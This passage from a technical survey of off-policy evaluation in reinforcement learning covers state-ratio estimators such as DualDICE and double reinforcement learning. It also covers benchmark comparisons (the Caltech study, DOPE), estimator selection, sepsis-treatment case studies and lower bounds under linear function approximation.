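A test function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere checks the balance of that state alone, while a smooth one checks a whole region. The true ratio makes L zero for every f. The method therefore looks for the w whose worst imbalance is smallest,

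min_w max_{f ∈ F} L(w, f)²

where F is a chosen class of test functions. It rescales w to an average of 1, because w = 0 would otherwise be a perfect solution.

In the shopping example, the guess w = 1 corrects for the new agent's choices on each page but not for how often it reaches each page. If each step on the product page earns 1, the new agent's estimated value under this guess is 0.5 per step instead of 0.75. By a theorem in the paper, the error in the value is exactly L(w, V^π), where V^π is the new policy's value function. Here L(w, f) is 0.3 × [f(product) − f(search)], and V^π is 0.83 higher on the product page than on the search page, so the size of the error is 0.3 × 0.83, or about 0.25.

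The maximum of L over F therefore bounds the error in the value if F contains V^π and its negative. If the candidates for w also include the true ratio, the smallest possible loss is zero, and the estimate is correct with unlimited data. This argument does not require Bellman completeness, which fitted Q evaluation relies on. But the operator must choose two function classes instead of one, and each must contain an unknown function.

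Searching for w and f together resembles the training of generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete. A kernel, a function k(s, s̄) that measures how similar two states are, makes the inner search unnecessary. Let F contain the functions of length at most 1 in the space that the kernel generates, and write Δ for the imbalance w(s)ρ(s,a) − w(s′) of one step. In that space, L(w, f) is the inner product of f with the function φ = E[Δ k(s′, ·)]. The maximum over all f of length 1 is just the length of φ, which gives a closed form:

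max_f L(w, f)² = E[ Δ × Δ̄ × k(s′, s̄′) ]

The bars mark a second logged step, drawn independently of the first. The loss is high when steps that end in similar states are out of balance in the same direction. In the shopping example, we can use a kernel that is 1 for two visits to the same page and 0 otherwise. The guess w = 1 then has a loss of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the true ratio has a loss of zero.

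The operator represents w with a neural network, computes this loss over all pairs in a random batch of logged steps, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The value estimate is then the weighted average of the logged rewards, Σ wρr / Σ wρ. For discounted rewards, the balance equation has an extra term, as if the agent returned to a starting state with probability 1 − γ after every step.

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested the method on a taxi problem with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic-light simulator. On the taxi problem, its estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy. Its errors fell as the logged runs grew longer, while those of importance sampling rose.

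### When the old policy is unknown

This form of the balance equation contains μ(a|s), so the operator must know the old policy's probabilities. The log must also come from a single policy that acts on the current state. But many operators have logs from several versions of an agent, some with no recorded probabilities. The one-step ratios in the loss can also vary widely and disrupt the network's training.

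*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removed all three problems by estimating the ratio for state-action pairs, w(s,a) = d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), where d^D is the distribution of the logged data, however those data were collected. The derivation has four steps.

1. For positive m, the expression ½mx² − nx is smallest at x = n/m. Applied to every state and action, this means that the function x minimising ½E_D[x²] − E_{d^π}[x] is the wanted ratio. The trouble is the second term, an average over visits by the new policy, which nobody has observed.
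2. Write x as a difference, x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from π. Along a run of the new policy, the amount subtracted at each step cancels the amount added at the next. Only the start of the run survives, so E_{d^π}[x] = (1−γ)E[ν(s_1, a_1)], with a_1 drawn from π.
3. The objective now needs only logged steps, logged starting states and actions sampled from the new policy. But it contains the square of an average over next states, and the log usually has just one next state for each step. Squaring that single observation would bias the result.
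4. Replace the square using the identity ½x² = max_ζ (xζ − ½ζ²). The average is no longer inside a square, and the problem becomes

min_ν max_ζ E_D[ (ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) ζ(s,a) − ½ζ(s,a)² ] − (1−γ)E[ν(s_1, a_1)]

At the solution, ζ(s,a) is the ratio. The function ν looks like a Q-function, and x is the amount by which ν violates the Bellman equation for a task without rewards. The operator uses the rewards only at the end, to average ζ × r over the log.

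On a small taxi task, where they could solve the equations exactly, Nachum and colleagues found that DualDICE and an earlier method based on the balance equation did about equally well. They then used neural networks on two control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm. The earlier method's estimates varied widely, and on the robot arm they were too unstable to be useful. DualDICE's estimates were close to the true values on both tasks, and were closer when the old policy resembled the new one.

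In 2020, Mousavi and colleagues proposed a more direct method, called black-box off-policy estimation. It gives every logged state-action pair a weight, moves the weighted data forward one step using the logged next state and an action from the target policy, and uses a kernel to measure how much the distribution has changed. The right weights leave the distribution unchanged. This condition is the same balance equation as before, but it doesn't use the old policy's probabilities. The method also works for long-run average rewards, where the cancellation in DualDICE fails because it requires γ below 1.

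### One ratio for each step

A run that starts at a login page and ends at a checkout never settles into a long-run pattern. For such tasks, Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate the new policy's state distribution step by step:

1. Take the share of logged runs that begin in each state as the distribution at step 1.
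2. For every state s at step t, estimate how often the new policy would move from there to s′. This is the sum of the one-step ratios of the runs that went from s to s′, divided by the number of runs that were in s.
3. Combine these probabilities with the distribution at step t to get the distribution at step t+1, and repeat until the end of the run.
4. In every state, average the ratio times the reward to estimate what the new policy earns there.
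5. Add up these rewards over all states and steps, weighted by the estimated distributions.

The procedure in effect learns a model of how states follow one another under the new policy. It does not have to learn what each action does, so it suits tasks with few states and many actions.

Step 3 still multiplies ratios, but it averages them first. In the running example, where the new policy takes the first action 90% of the time, the average ratio over 1,000 runs at one step has a standard deviation of 0.025 around its true value of 1. The product of twenty such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Trajectory weighting multiplies before averaging, and the average of 1,000 twenty-step products has a standard deviation of 4.5.

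Xie and colleagues proved that, for a large enough log, the mean squared error is at most

(4/n) × τ_a × τ_s × (Tσ² + T³R²)

where τ_a is the largest one-step ratio, τ_s the largest state ratio, σ² a bound on the variance of a reward and R the largest expected reward. They describe it as the first bound for off-policy evaluation that is polynomial in the horizon. Part of the T³ is due to scale, since the total reward can grow with T and its square with T². When the total does not grow with the run, as in a game with one prize at the end, the error grows only in proportion to T.

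### Double reinforcement learning

The bound of Xie and colleagues exceeds the lowest possible error by up to a factor of T. Jiang and Li had already derived the lowest possible error, with state ratios in place of cumulative ones, for a finite number of states and actions. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) extends this result to continuous states and actions and constructs an estimator that reaches the lowest possible error.

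Write w_t(s,a) for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of being in state s and taking action a at step t. For large logs, and for estimators that do not react erratically to undetectable changes in the environment, the limit is

n × (mean squared error) ≥ Var(V(s_1)) + Σ_t E_μ[ w_t² × Var(r_t + V(s_{t+1}) | s_t, a_t) ]

If no state ratio exceeds C, the right-hand side is at most C times the variance of the total reward in a live run. This is because one factor of w_t turns an average over the old policy's visits into an average over the new policy's, the other factor is at most C, and the remaining variances are parts of the variance of a live run. An estimator that reaches the limit is therefore at least as precise with n logged runs as an average over n/C live runs, at any horizon. Kallus and Uehara state the bound as C × R² × T², where R is the largest reward.

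Their estimator needs two fitted functions, Q̂ for the value of each action and ŵ_t for the state ratio. Statisticians call them nuisance functions, because the operator has to estimate them without being interested in them. The estimate is

v̂ = (1/n) Σ_i { V̂(s_1) + Σ_t ŵ_t(s_t, a_t) × [ r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ] }

which is the doubly robust estimator with ŵ_t in place of ρ_{1:t}. The operator splits the log as Jiang and Li did, so that the formula applies to each run only functions fitted on other runs. This is cross-fitting, and it allows the use of flexible methods such as neural networks.

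As with the earlier doubly robust estimators, the bias depends only on the product of the two functions' errors. So the estimates of these functions can converge as slowly as about n^{−1/4} while the final estimate still converges at the usual n^{−1/2}. With n = 10,000 runs, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01.

The value function also removes a weakness of using state weighting alone, which is that the variance depends on how the operator estimates the state ratio. One method is to average the cumulative ratios of all runs that reach a state, since their expected value is the state ratio. Kallus and Uehara show that the variance then includes the squared difference between the cumulative ratio and the state ratio, which grows exponentially with the horizon. In the running example, the average of 1,000 cumulative ratios over 19 steps has a standard deviation of 3.5, although the quantity it estimates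 is 1.

The table compares the estimators on the running example with 1,000 logged runs, using the large-sample formulas.

| Estimator | Standard error, T = 20 (true value 11.2) | Standard error, T = 100 (true value 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 9.1 | 3.6 billion |
| Doubly robust, perfect value function | 3.5 | 1.4 billion |
| Step-by-step estimate of Xie and colleagues | 0.77 | 8.3 |
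| State weighting, true ratio known | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Double reinforcement learning, both functions accurate | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The exponential growth disappears in the last three rows. But there is still a gap between 8.3 and 0.26, which comes from having to estimate a ratio whose true value is 1 at every step, and this gap widens with the horizon.

If an operator recorded the old policy's probabilities, the ordinary doubly robust estimator has exact weights, whereas double reinforcement learning still has to estimate the state ratio. Kallus and Uehara therefore call the ordinary estimator more robust, although its variance is higher.

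So far, every step has had its own ratio and value function, which allows the environment to change during a run. A companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019), studies the case where the rules stay the same throughout. Every step then provides evidence about the same two functions, and the best possible mean squared error in estimating the reward per step falls like 1/(nT) instead of 1/n. A single long run is enough, provided that the influence of past states fades quickly and the state ratios are bounded. If the rules can change from step to step, evaluating an endless discounted task is feasible only when the two policies are close, because the state ratio at step t must grow more slowly than γ^{−t}.

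### Short runs on which state weighting does worse

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill showed, with counterexamples only two steps long, that removing ratios from a product does not always lower the variance, even when the state ratio is known exactly.

One of them has the same form as the running example with the more cautious target policy, which picks the first action 60% of the time and has ratios of 1.2 and 0.8. The second action earns 1 and the first earns nothing, which makes the new policy's value 0.8. Both first actions lead to the same state, so the state ratio is 1. The four possible runs are equally likely in the log, and each gives the following estimates:

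| Actions | Trajectory weighting | Per-decision weighting | State weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First, second | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Second, first | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second, second | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The ranking is the reverse of what one would expect because the new policy takes the rewarded action less often than the old one, so the best runs in the log have the lowest weights. Trajectory weighting multiplies the last run's total of 2 by 0.64, which pulls it towards the average, while state weighting multiplies it by 0.8 and so pulls it less.

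The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. Splitting each estimate into the contributions of its two steps shows where the difference comes from:

| Weighting | Variance, step 1 | Variance, step 2 | Twice the covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 0.173 | 0.173 | −0.115 | 0.230 |
| Per-decision | 0.160 | 0.173 | −0.064 | 0.269 |
| State | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.320 |

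Removing a ratio lowers the variance of a single step's contribution. It also removes a negative covariance between the steps, which in this example raises the total variance by more than the first effect lowers it. In another of the counterexamples, state weighting has a lower variance (0.52) than trajectory weighting (0.54) but a higher one than per-decision weighting (0.45).

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill treat all three estimators as forms of one method, which they call conditional importance sampling. Each replaces the full trajectory weight on a reward with its average, given some information about the run. Trajectory weighting conditions on the entire run, per-decision weighting on the run up to the reward, and state weighting on the current state and action. This averaging can never raise the variance of a single weighted reward, but it can raise the variance of their sum, because each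 weight is conditioned on different information and the covariances between weighted rewards may rise or fall. State weighting is guaranteed to have no more variance than per-decision weighting if it does not increase the covariance between any two steps.

If the two-step example continues with the same choice at every step, trajectory weighting still has lower variance than state weighting up to ten steps. At twenty steps, its variance is 28, compared with 3.2 for state weighting. The older estimators, which also need no fitted ratio, may therefore be better for a task with five decisions and two similar policies.

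### What the T² bound assumes

Liu, Bacon and Brunskill proved that, for long runs, the variance of state weighting grows no faster than T². Its standard error therefore grows no faster than T. The total reward can also grow in proportion to T, so the error need not grow relative to the value being estimated.

They also show that the bound cannot be improved in general. In their example, the first action sends the agent down one of two corridors, each T steps long. One gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the corridor with rewards. All states in that corridor have a ratio of 2, so a logged run gives an estimate of either 2T or 0, and the variance is T². With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 3% of the true value for any T.

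The proof assumes that the one-step ratios and the state ratios are bounded, and that the state distributions of both policies vary smoothly enough at late steps. It also assumes that the true state ratio is known. If the ratio is instead estimated with mean squared error ε, the bound on the estimator's mean squared error becomes proportional to T²(1 + ε), and part of that error is now bias. State weighting therefore avoids the exponential growth only if the ratio is not too large and can be estimated well.

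The ratio is hard to estimate well with neural networks. The error bound for DualDICE has one term for how well the networks can represent the two functions, one for how far the training stops from the optimum, and one for the size of the log. Larger networks reduce the first term but make the second difficult to control. In theory, replacing the square in the DualDICE objective with any of a family of convex functions leads to the same ratio. Yet in the tests of Nachum and colleagues, a power of 1.5 often gave much lower errors than the square, so the training was evidently not reaching the theoretical solution. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used DualDICE for comparison on simulated robot-arm tasks and reports that some of the estimated ratios were negative, which is impossible for a ratio of two frequencies.

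The size of the ratio depends only on the task and the two policies, so a better algorithm cannot change it. If the ring is cut at one point, it becomes a corridor in which an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is. The old policy then spends most of its time at the clockwise end and the new one at the other end. With five states, the new policy spends 89% of its steps in a state that the old policy occupies in one step out of 7,381, and the ratio there is 6,561. With eleven states, the ratio is 3.5 billion. These ratios do not depend on the length of the run, but they are still a problem for an operator with only 1,000 runs of a hundred steps.

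The state ratio can also grow with the horizon. In the task from Guo and colleagues, where the agent is rewarded only if every action is correct, the state just shows whether the agent has made a mistake yet. A single sequence of actions leads to the state without mistakes, so the state ratio there after t actions equals the cumulative ratio, 2^t. The two ratios are also equal in every state when the state is the agent's entire history.

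## What the benchmarks found, from 2018 on

The error bounds for these estimators depend on quantities that an operator rarely knows, such as the largest state ratio or how closely a neural network can fit the true value function, so the bounds don't determine which estimator to use on a given log. Researchers have therefore compared estimators on simulated tasks, where they can also run the target policy and measure its actual return.

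### The Caltech study

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators on eight tasks. Four of the estimators use importance weights. Eight are direct methods, and they classify the kernel-based state weighting of Liu, Tang and colleagues as one of these. The other 21 are hybrids, each of which adds a doubly robust, weighted doubly robust or MAGIC correction to one of the other seven direct methods. Voloshin and colleagues published their software as the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) with the 2021 version of the study.

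The shortest tasks are small graphs with 2 to 16 steps, some of which hide part of the state. Two grid worlds last 25 steps, and three versions of mountain car last 250. The longest task is Enduro, an Atari driving game, with 1,000 steps. The estimator receives the agent's position in some tasks and only the pixels on the screen in others. Voloshin and colleagues computed each true value from 10,000 live runs, repeated every experiment ten times, and divided the mean squared error by the square of the true value. They then counted how often each estimator came within 10% of the best one.

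| Estimator | Conditions that suit it | Near the best |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | Badly misspecified model | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation | Random environment, large policy gap | 23.7% |
| State weighting | Long horizon, small policy gap, good kernel | 19.0% |
| MAGIC with Q(λ) | Badly misspecified model, ample compute | 17.3% |
| Q(λ), a multi-step form of fitted Q evaluation | Moderate policy gap, ample compute | 15.0% |
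| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | Short horizon, small policy gap | 4.7% |

No estimator was near the best in even a third of the conditions. Weighted per-decision importance sampling was usually the best of the four weighting methods, although it had done fairly poorly in tests by Precup and colleagues.

State weighting did much better than importance sampling on long tasks, as the theory predicts. When there were few enough states to list in a table, it was competitive even if the two policies were far apart. It was less reliable when the state was an image, because the kernel then has to measure how similar two images are, and it could fall behind other direct methods. On Enduro, none of the direct methods convincingly beat a plain average of the logged returns, which amounts to assuming that the new policy is as good as the old one.

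Doubly robust estimators often did worse than the value functions they were meant to correct, mainly when there was little logged data, the environment was random, the old and new policies differed greatly, or the old policy's probabilities had to be estimated. Jiang and Li's variance formula explains part of this, since the cumulative ratios multiply whatever randomness the value function cannot predict. These hybrid estimators clearly did best on the graph environments with hidden state, where the value function was badly wrong and runs lasted at most eight steps.

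Voloshin and colleagues also dispute that the horizon always matters most. They measured the policy gap over a whole run by raising the largest one-step ratio to the power of the horizon, T. Starting from a short task and two similar policies, they increased this number by the same amount in two ways. Lengthening the task made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while making the policies less similar made them about 100 times less accurate.

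This result is compatible with exponential growth, because the same value of the measure can correspond to very different variances. In the running example, four steps with a largest ratio of 1.8 and thirteen steps with a largest ratio of 1.2 both give a value between 10 and 11, but the mean squared weight is 7.2 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. An operator therefore can't rely on a short task to keep the variance low if the new agent behaves very differently from the old one.

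### DOPE: error, rank correlation and regret

An operator often has several candidate agents and wants to know which to deploy. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a benchmark, known as DOPE, that tests this directly. Each task comes with a log and between 10 and 96 target policies of varying quality, whose true values they computed from at least 1,000 live runs each. They scored the estimators in three ways:

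- Absolute error is the distance between a policy's estimated and true value.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- Regret@k is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best one among the k policies with the highest estimates. Fu and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best and the worst policy.

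Suppose four shopping agents complete 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of their orders. One estimator gives 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Its average error is 40 points, but its rank correlation is 1 and its regret@1 is zero. A second estimator gives 12%, 18%, 36% and 34%. Its average error is 4 points, but its rank correlation is 0.8. An operator who chose the agent with the highest estimate would deploy the third agent instead of the fourth and lose 10 points of completion rate, a normalised regret of 0.33.

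DOPE has two sets of simulated control tasks. In the first, RL Unplugged, the logs cover a wide range of behaviour and the target policies were trained on those logs, so the policies tend to stay close to the data. In the second, D4RL, the logs come from sources such as random actions, human demonstrations or a single expert, and the target policies were trained separately. DOPE does not supply the old policy's probabilities, so importance sampling has to use fitted ones. The table gives medians over tasks, with errors in units of reward, which differ between the two sets.

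| Estimator | RL Unplugged: error | Rank correlation | Regret@5 | D4RL: error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 | – | – | – |
| Fitted Q evaluation, distributional | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Learned model, feed-forward | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | – | – | – |
| Fitted Q evaluation, least squares | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 398 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
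| Weighted doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 412 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| State weighting (DICE) | 31.4 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 530 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| State weighting (variational power method) | 46.2 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 586 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 | 604 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The best learned model predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, each given the ones before it. Its lead contradicts a finding of the Caltech study, in which learned models were among the worst direct methods outside small tabular tasks. DOPE's tasks differ in that they describe a state with at most 111 numbers rather than an image, but the models had also improved. Later work supports the DOPE result. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) names another kind of learned model, the energy-based transition model, as the state of the art on DOPE. In the 768-step test of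 Goli and colleagues, even the ordinary one-step model had a lower error than fitted Q evaluation.

The two methods that estimate state ratios ranked the policies hardly better than chance. Fu and colleagues found this somewhat surprising and suggest two explanations. These methods do well when the old policy is a noisy copy of the new one, which was not the case here, and value functions and learned models benefit from years of engineering on similar control tasks. Goli and colleagues still describe state-ratio methods as weak on complex tasks when the policies differ, though they cite the DOPE results for this. State-ratio methods have therefore not been the best choice in practice, even though they avoid exponential variance in theory.

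On D4RL, fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator ranked policies much less accurately than on RL Unplugged, while importance sampling ranked them more accurately than it had there, matching both. Importance sampling had the highest median error on D4RL but the lowest median regret. It was also the only method with a rank correlation consistently above zero on a set of maze tasks that require planning ahead. Its accuracy varied widely between individual tasks, and an operator could not have known in advance whether it would rank policies well or badly. On RL Unplugged, its rank correlation was 0.91 for making a simulated humanoid run and −0.72 for a robot arm inserting a ball.

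### Why ranking is easier than estimating values

Write the estimate for policy i as its true value plus a bias b that all candidates share plus an individual error e_i. The shared part cancels when the operator compares two candidates:

v̂_i − v̂_j = (v_i − v_j) + (e_i − e_j)

A comparison of two policies is correct as long as the errors in their estimates don't outweigh the true difference between them. *DT²* (2026) uses fitted Q evaluation to compare pairs of policies because its systematic errors tend to cancel. Estimates for language-model agents can also have large errors and still rank the agents mostly correctly. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the estimate was 0.508 for an agent with a true success rate of 0.165, but only one neighbouring pair among the five agents was in the wrong order.

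The log affects how much of the error the candidate policies share. In DOPE's half-cheetah task, where a two-legged robot learns to run, fitted Q evaluation had an average error of 1,031 and a rank correlation of 0.78 with an expert's log. With a log of random actions, the average error for the same policies was slightly lower, at 938, but the ranking was far worse, with a correlation of −0.11.

Candidate policies that stay near the logged behaviour are easier to rank. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks for policies trained to stay close to the data. The correlations were lower for policies from an algorithm without this restriction, and quite low on the hardest tasks.

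Ranking can fail when the bias affects one candidate more than the others. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, simulated a debt collector with a million loans, where facts missing from the log influenced both whom the old policy contacted and who paid. The estimators undervalued a policy of visiting debtors at home by about a fifth. This policy was the best candidate when value meant cash received, without subtracting the cost of contacting debtors, but the estimators failed to rank it first in nearly every run. Under another definition of value it was the worst candidate, so the error did not affect the choice. The horizon did not cause the error, because each candidate made only the first decision and the old policy made the rest.

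A shortlist with small regret can also be risky. If an operator tries the five highest-ranked agents on real customers, regret@5 depends only on the best of them, even if the other four do harm. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) instead proposes SharpeRatio@k, which divides the best shortlisted policy's improvement over the old policy by the spread of values in the shortlist.

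### Choosing an estimator's settings without the truth

Nearly all the better estimators in these comparisons have their own settings, such as network size, learning rate or kernel. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. An operator uses off-policy evaluation to choose among agents because live tests are too expensive, so the operator can't use live tests to choose the evaluation's settings either.

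The benchmarks also had to find a way to choose the estimators' settings. Voloshin and colleagues took them from publications and released code, or asked the developers. Fu and colleagues tuned the variational power method on one task using the true values, then kept those settings for all the others. An operator can't tune this way on a new task, because its true values are unknown.

The obvious substitute is to check each fitted Q-function on held-out data by comparing its value for each step with the reward plus its value for the next state. The average squared difference is easy to compute, but when the environment is random it can be smaller for a wrong function than for the true one. Suppose a search leads half the time to a page where the order succeeds, with a reward of 1, and half the time to a page where it fails. The true values of the search, the good page and the bad page are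 0.5, 1 and 0. A rival function that assigns them 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 has a smaller average squared difference.

| | Squared difference at the search | At the second page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rival function | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The rival function scores better even though its value for the whole task is wrong. The score penalises the true function for the chance outcome of the search, which no function could predict, and the rival reduces this penalty by giving the two pages more similar values.

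Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem with LSTD-Tournament. It multiplies each difference by a candidate's value for that step, then averages the products without squaring the differences, so chance outcomes cancel. It repeats this with each candidate as the multiplier and picks the function whose largest average, ignoring signs, is smallest. In the example, the true function scores 0 with either multiplier. The rival scores 0 when multiplied by its own values but 0.1 when multiplied by the true ones, so the method picks the true function.

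This guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct, and it weakens when two candidates are nearly proportional, as they may be if they come from similar settings. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) uses the differences between candidates as multipliers, which removes both requirements but adds a condition on how the target policy's dynamics relate to the log. This method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on a hopping robot. On the full D4RL part of DOPE, LSTD-Tournament was slightly ahead, but the differences between the methods were small relative to the remaining error. Better selection has so far not solved the harder DOPE tasks, and no selector can do better than its best candidate.

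*Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning* (2024) generates many synthetic tasks where the target policy's true value is known, measures each estimator's error on them, and trains a model to predict which estimator will have the lowest error on a new task. The prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the synthetic tasks resemble the new one.

### Sepsis treatment: 25 patients out of 3,855

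Hospitals cannot check an estimate by running the new policy on patients, so misleading estimates are especially hard to detect. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem using records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise.

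Researchers learned a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855. The policy recommended one treatment at each step, so a patient's record had a nonzero weight only if the doctors had followed every recommendation. On average, only 25 records met this condition. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment left only 167 records with nonzero weight.

The 25 remaining patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Longer stays are less likely to match the policy throughout because each interval gives the doctors another chance to depart from it. If they agree with the policy 70% of the time, 17% of five-interval stays match throughout, compared with 1% of thirteen-interval stays. The estimate therefore mostly reflected patients who left intensive care, or died, within a day.

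Gottesman and colleagues tried several estimators on the same data. The unweighted ones returned values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A learned model gave about 50, which would mean that no patient died, although 21% of the real patients had. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors under the weighted doubly robust estimator, but this advantage disappeared with weighted per-decision importance sampling, under which the best policy appeared to be never treating anyone. The only records that matched this policy were those of untreated patients, who had been less ill to begin with.

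Gottesman and colleagues also undermined a popular argument for learned policies. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero, which seemed to show that the policy was right. Gottesman's group drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and got similar U-shaped curves. For the blood-pressure drugs, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plot, so almost any policy would have produced this pattern.

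They advised researchers to report the effective sample size and to evaluate only policies that resemble what doctors already do. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* illustrates this approach with policies for patients with low blood pressure that make a recommendation only where doctors treat similar patients in several different ways. The effective sample size was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice and a few hundred or fewer in other recent attempts on the same data. Some researchers instead gave the off-policy estimates less prominence. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment* reports them only in a supplement, on the grounds that a policy of withholding treatment could score misleadingly well.

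Larger datasets and newer policies have not removed the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports an effective sample size of 94 out of 44,894 patients and a largest weight of 9.8 × 10^14. It also checks a doubly robust estimate against one from fitted Q evaluation. The two differed by 0.055, above the study's limit of 0.02, but by only 0.007 after the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because several of the simpler estimators in the debt-collection simulation agreed closely while making the same error.

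*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) also studies sepsis treatment, but with policies based on language models. For one policy, the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, even after the one-step ratios were capped, which affected 47% of the ratios. The study relies on fitted Q evaluation instead, and notes that the effective sample size doesn't measure how much data that method can use. Fitted Q evaluation can learn from patients whose treatment matched the policy for only part of their stay, but with so few complete matches, the log provides almost no independent check on its estimate.

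## Proved limits, 2020 to 2025: weak features, hidden state and long memory

An estimator can fail on a benchmark because it is poor or because the log contains too little information. A lower bound can show that the log is insufficient. The usual proof constructs two environments that produce almost identical logs but give the target policy very different values. Until the log is large enough to distinguish them, any estimator will be wrong in at least one. Jiang and Li's bound covered unbiased estimators on problems where each state can be reached by only one history. The later results cover all estimators, and most assume that the operator also has a class of functions that contains the true value function.

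### Linear value functions and a nearly fair coin

A common way to handle many states is to describe each state and action by d numbers, called features, and assume that the Q-function is a weighted sum of them. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a favourable case, in which the weighted sum is exactly right for every policy and the log covers all directions in feature space equally well. With one decision, the problem is then an ordinary linear regression, which needs little data, but with T decisions, some problems need on the order of (d/2)^T samples.

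Their construction has two actions and, at each step, m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state.

- From any state, the first action leads to the special state of the next step. The second action keeps the agent in the same place.
- Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where they give +1 or −1 with a mean of r_0.
- For the first action, the features of the ordinary states are m perpendicular vectors of length 1. The special state's features are the sum of these vectors divided by √m.
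- The log contains steps from the ordinary states only, with both actions equally often.

At the last step an ordinary state is worth r_0, so by linearity the special state is worth m × r_0/√m = √m r_0. One step earlier, taking the first action in an ordinary state is worth √m r_0, because it leads to that special state. The special state at this earlier step is therefore worth m r_0. Every further step multiplies the value by √m, and a run that starts in the special state is worth m^{T/2} r_0. (The special states give rewards that make these values correct, but the log never shows them.)

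In one environment r_0 is 0, and in another it is m^{−T/2}. Every policy is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The logs differ only in the final rewards, which come from a fair coin in the first environment and a slightly biased coin in the second. With eight features and ten steps, the biased coin's mean reward is about 0.001. Telling the coins apart then takes about a million tosses, and with twenty steps it takes about a trillion.

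Good coverage of the features lets the operator extrapolate to the special state with an error that is moderate for one step. But that estimate becomes the regression target for all m ordinary states one step earlier. These targets share the same error, so it doesn't average out. The next extrapolation adds m copies of the error and divides by √m, which makes it √m times larger. The least-squares estimate is unbiased in this example, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the method never multiplies importance ratios.

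Bellman completeness would rule out this example. Suppose the current guess for the next special state is V. The regression target for the special state is its reward plus V, but linearity requires it to be √m V. These agree only when V is the true value, so the class contains the true Q-function but not the targets built from wrong guesses.

In the first version, the target policy spends its whole run in states that the log never shows. To address this, Wang and colleagues give a variant in which a single policy generates the log and visits every state, though it never takes the target policy's action in the special state. The required data still grow exponentially. Both versions have few states, so a log that included every state and action would solve the problem.

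### When the operator can choose the log

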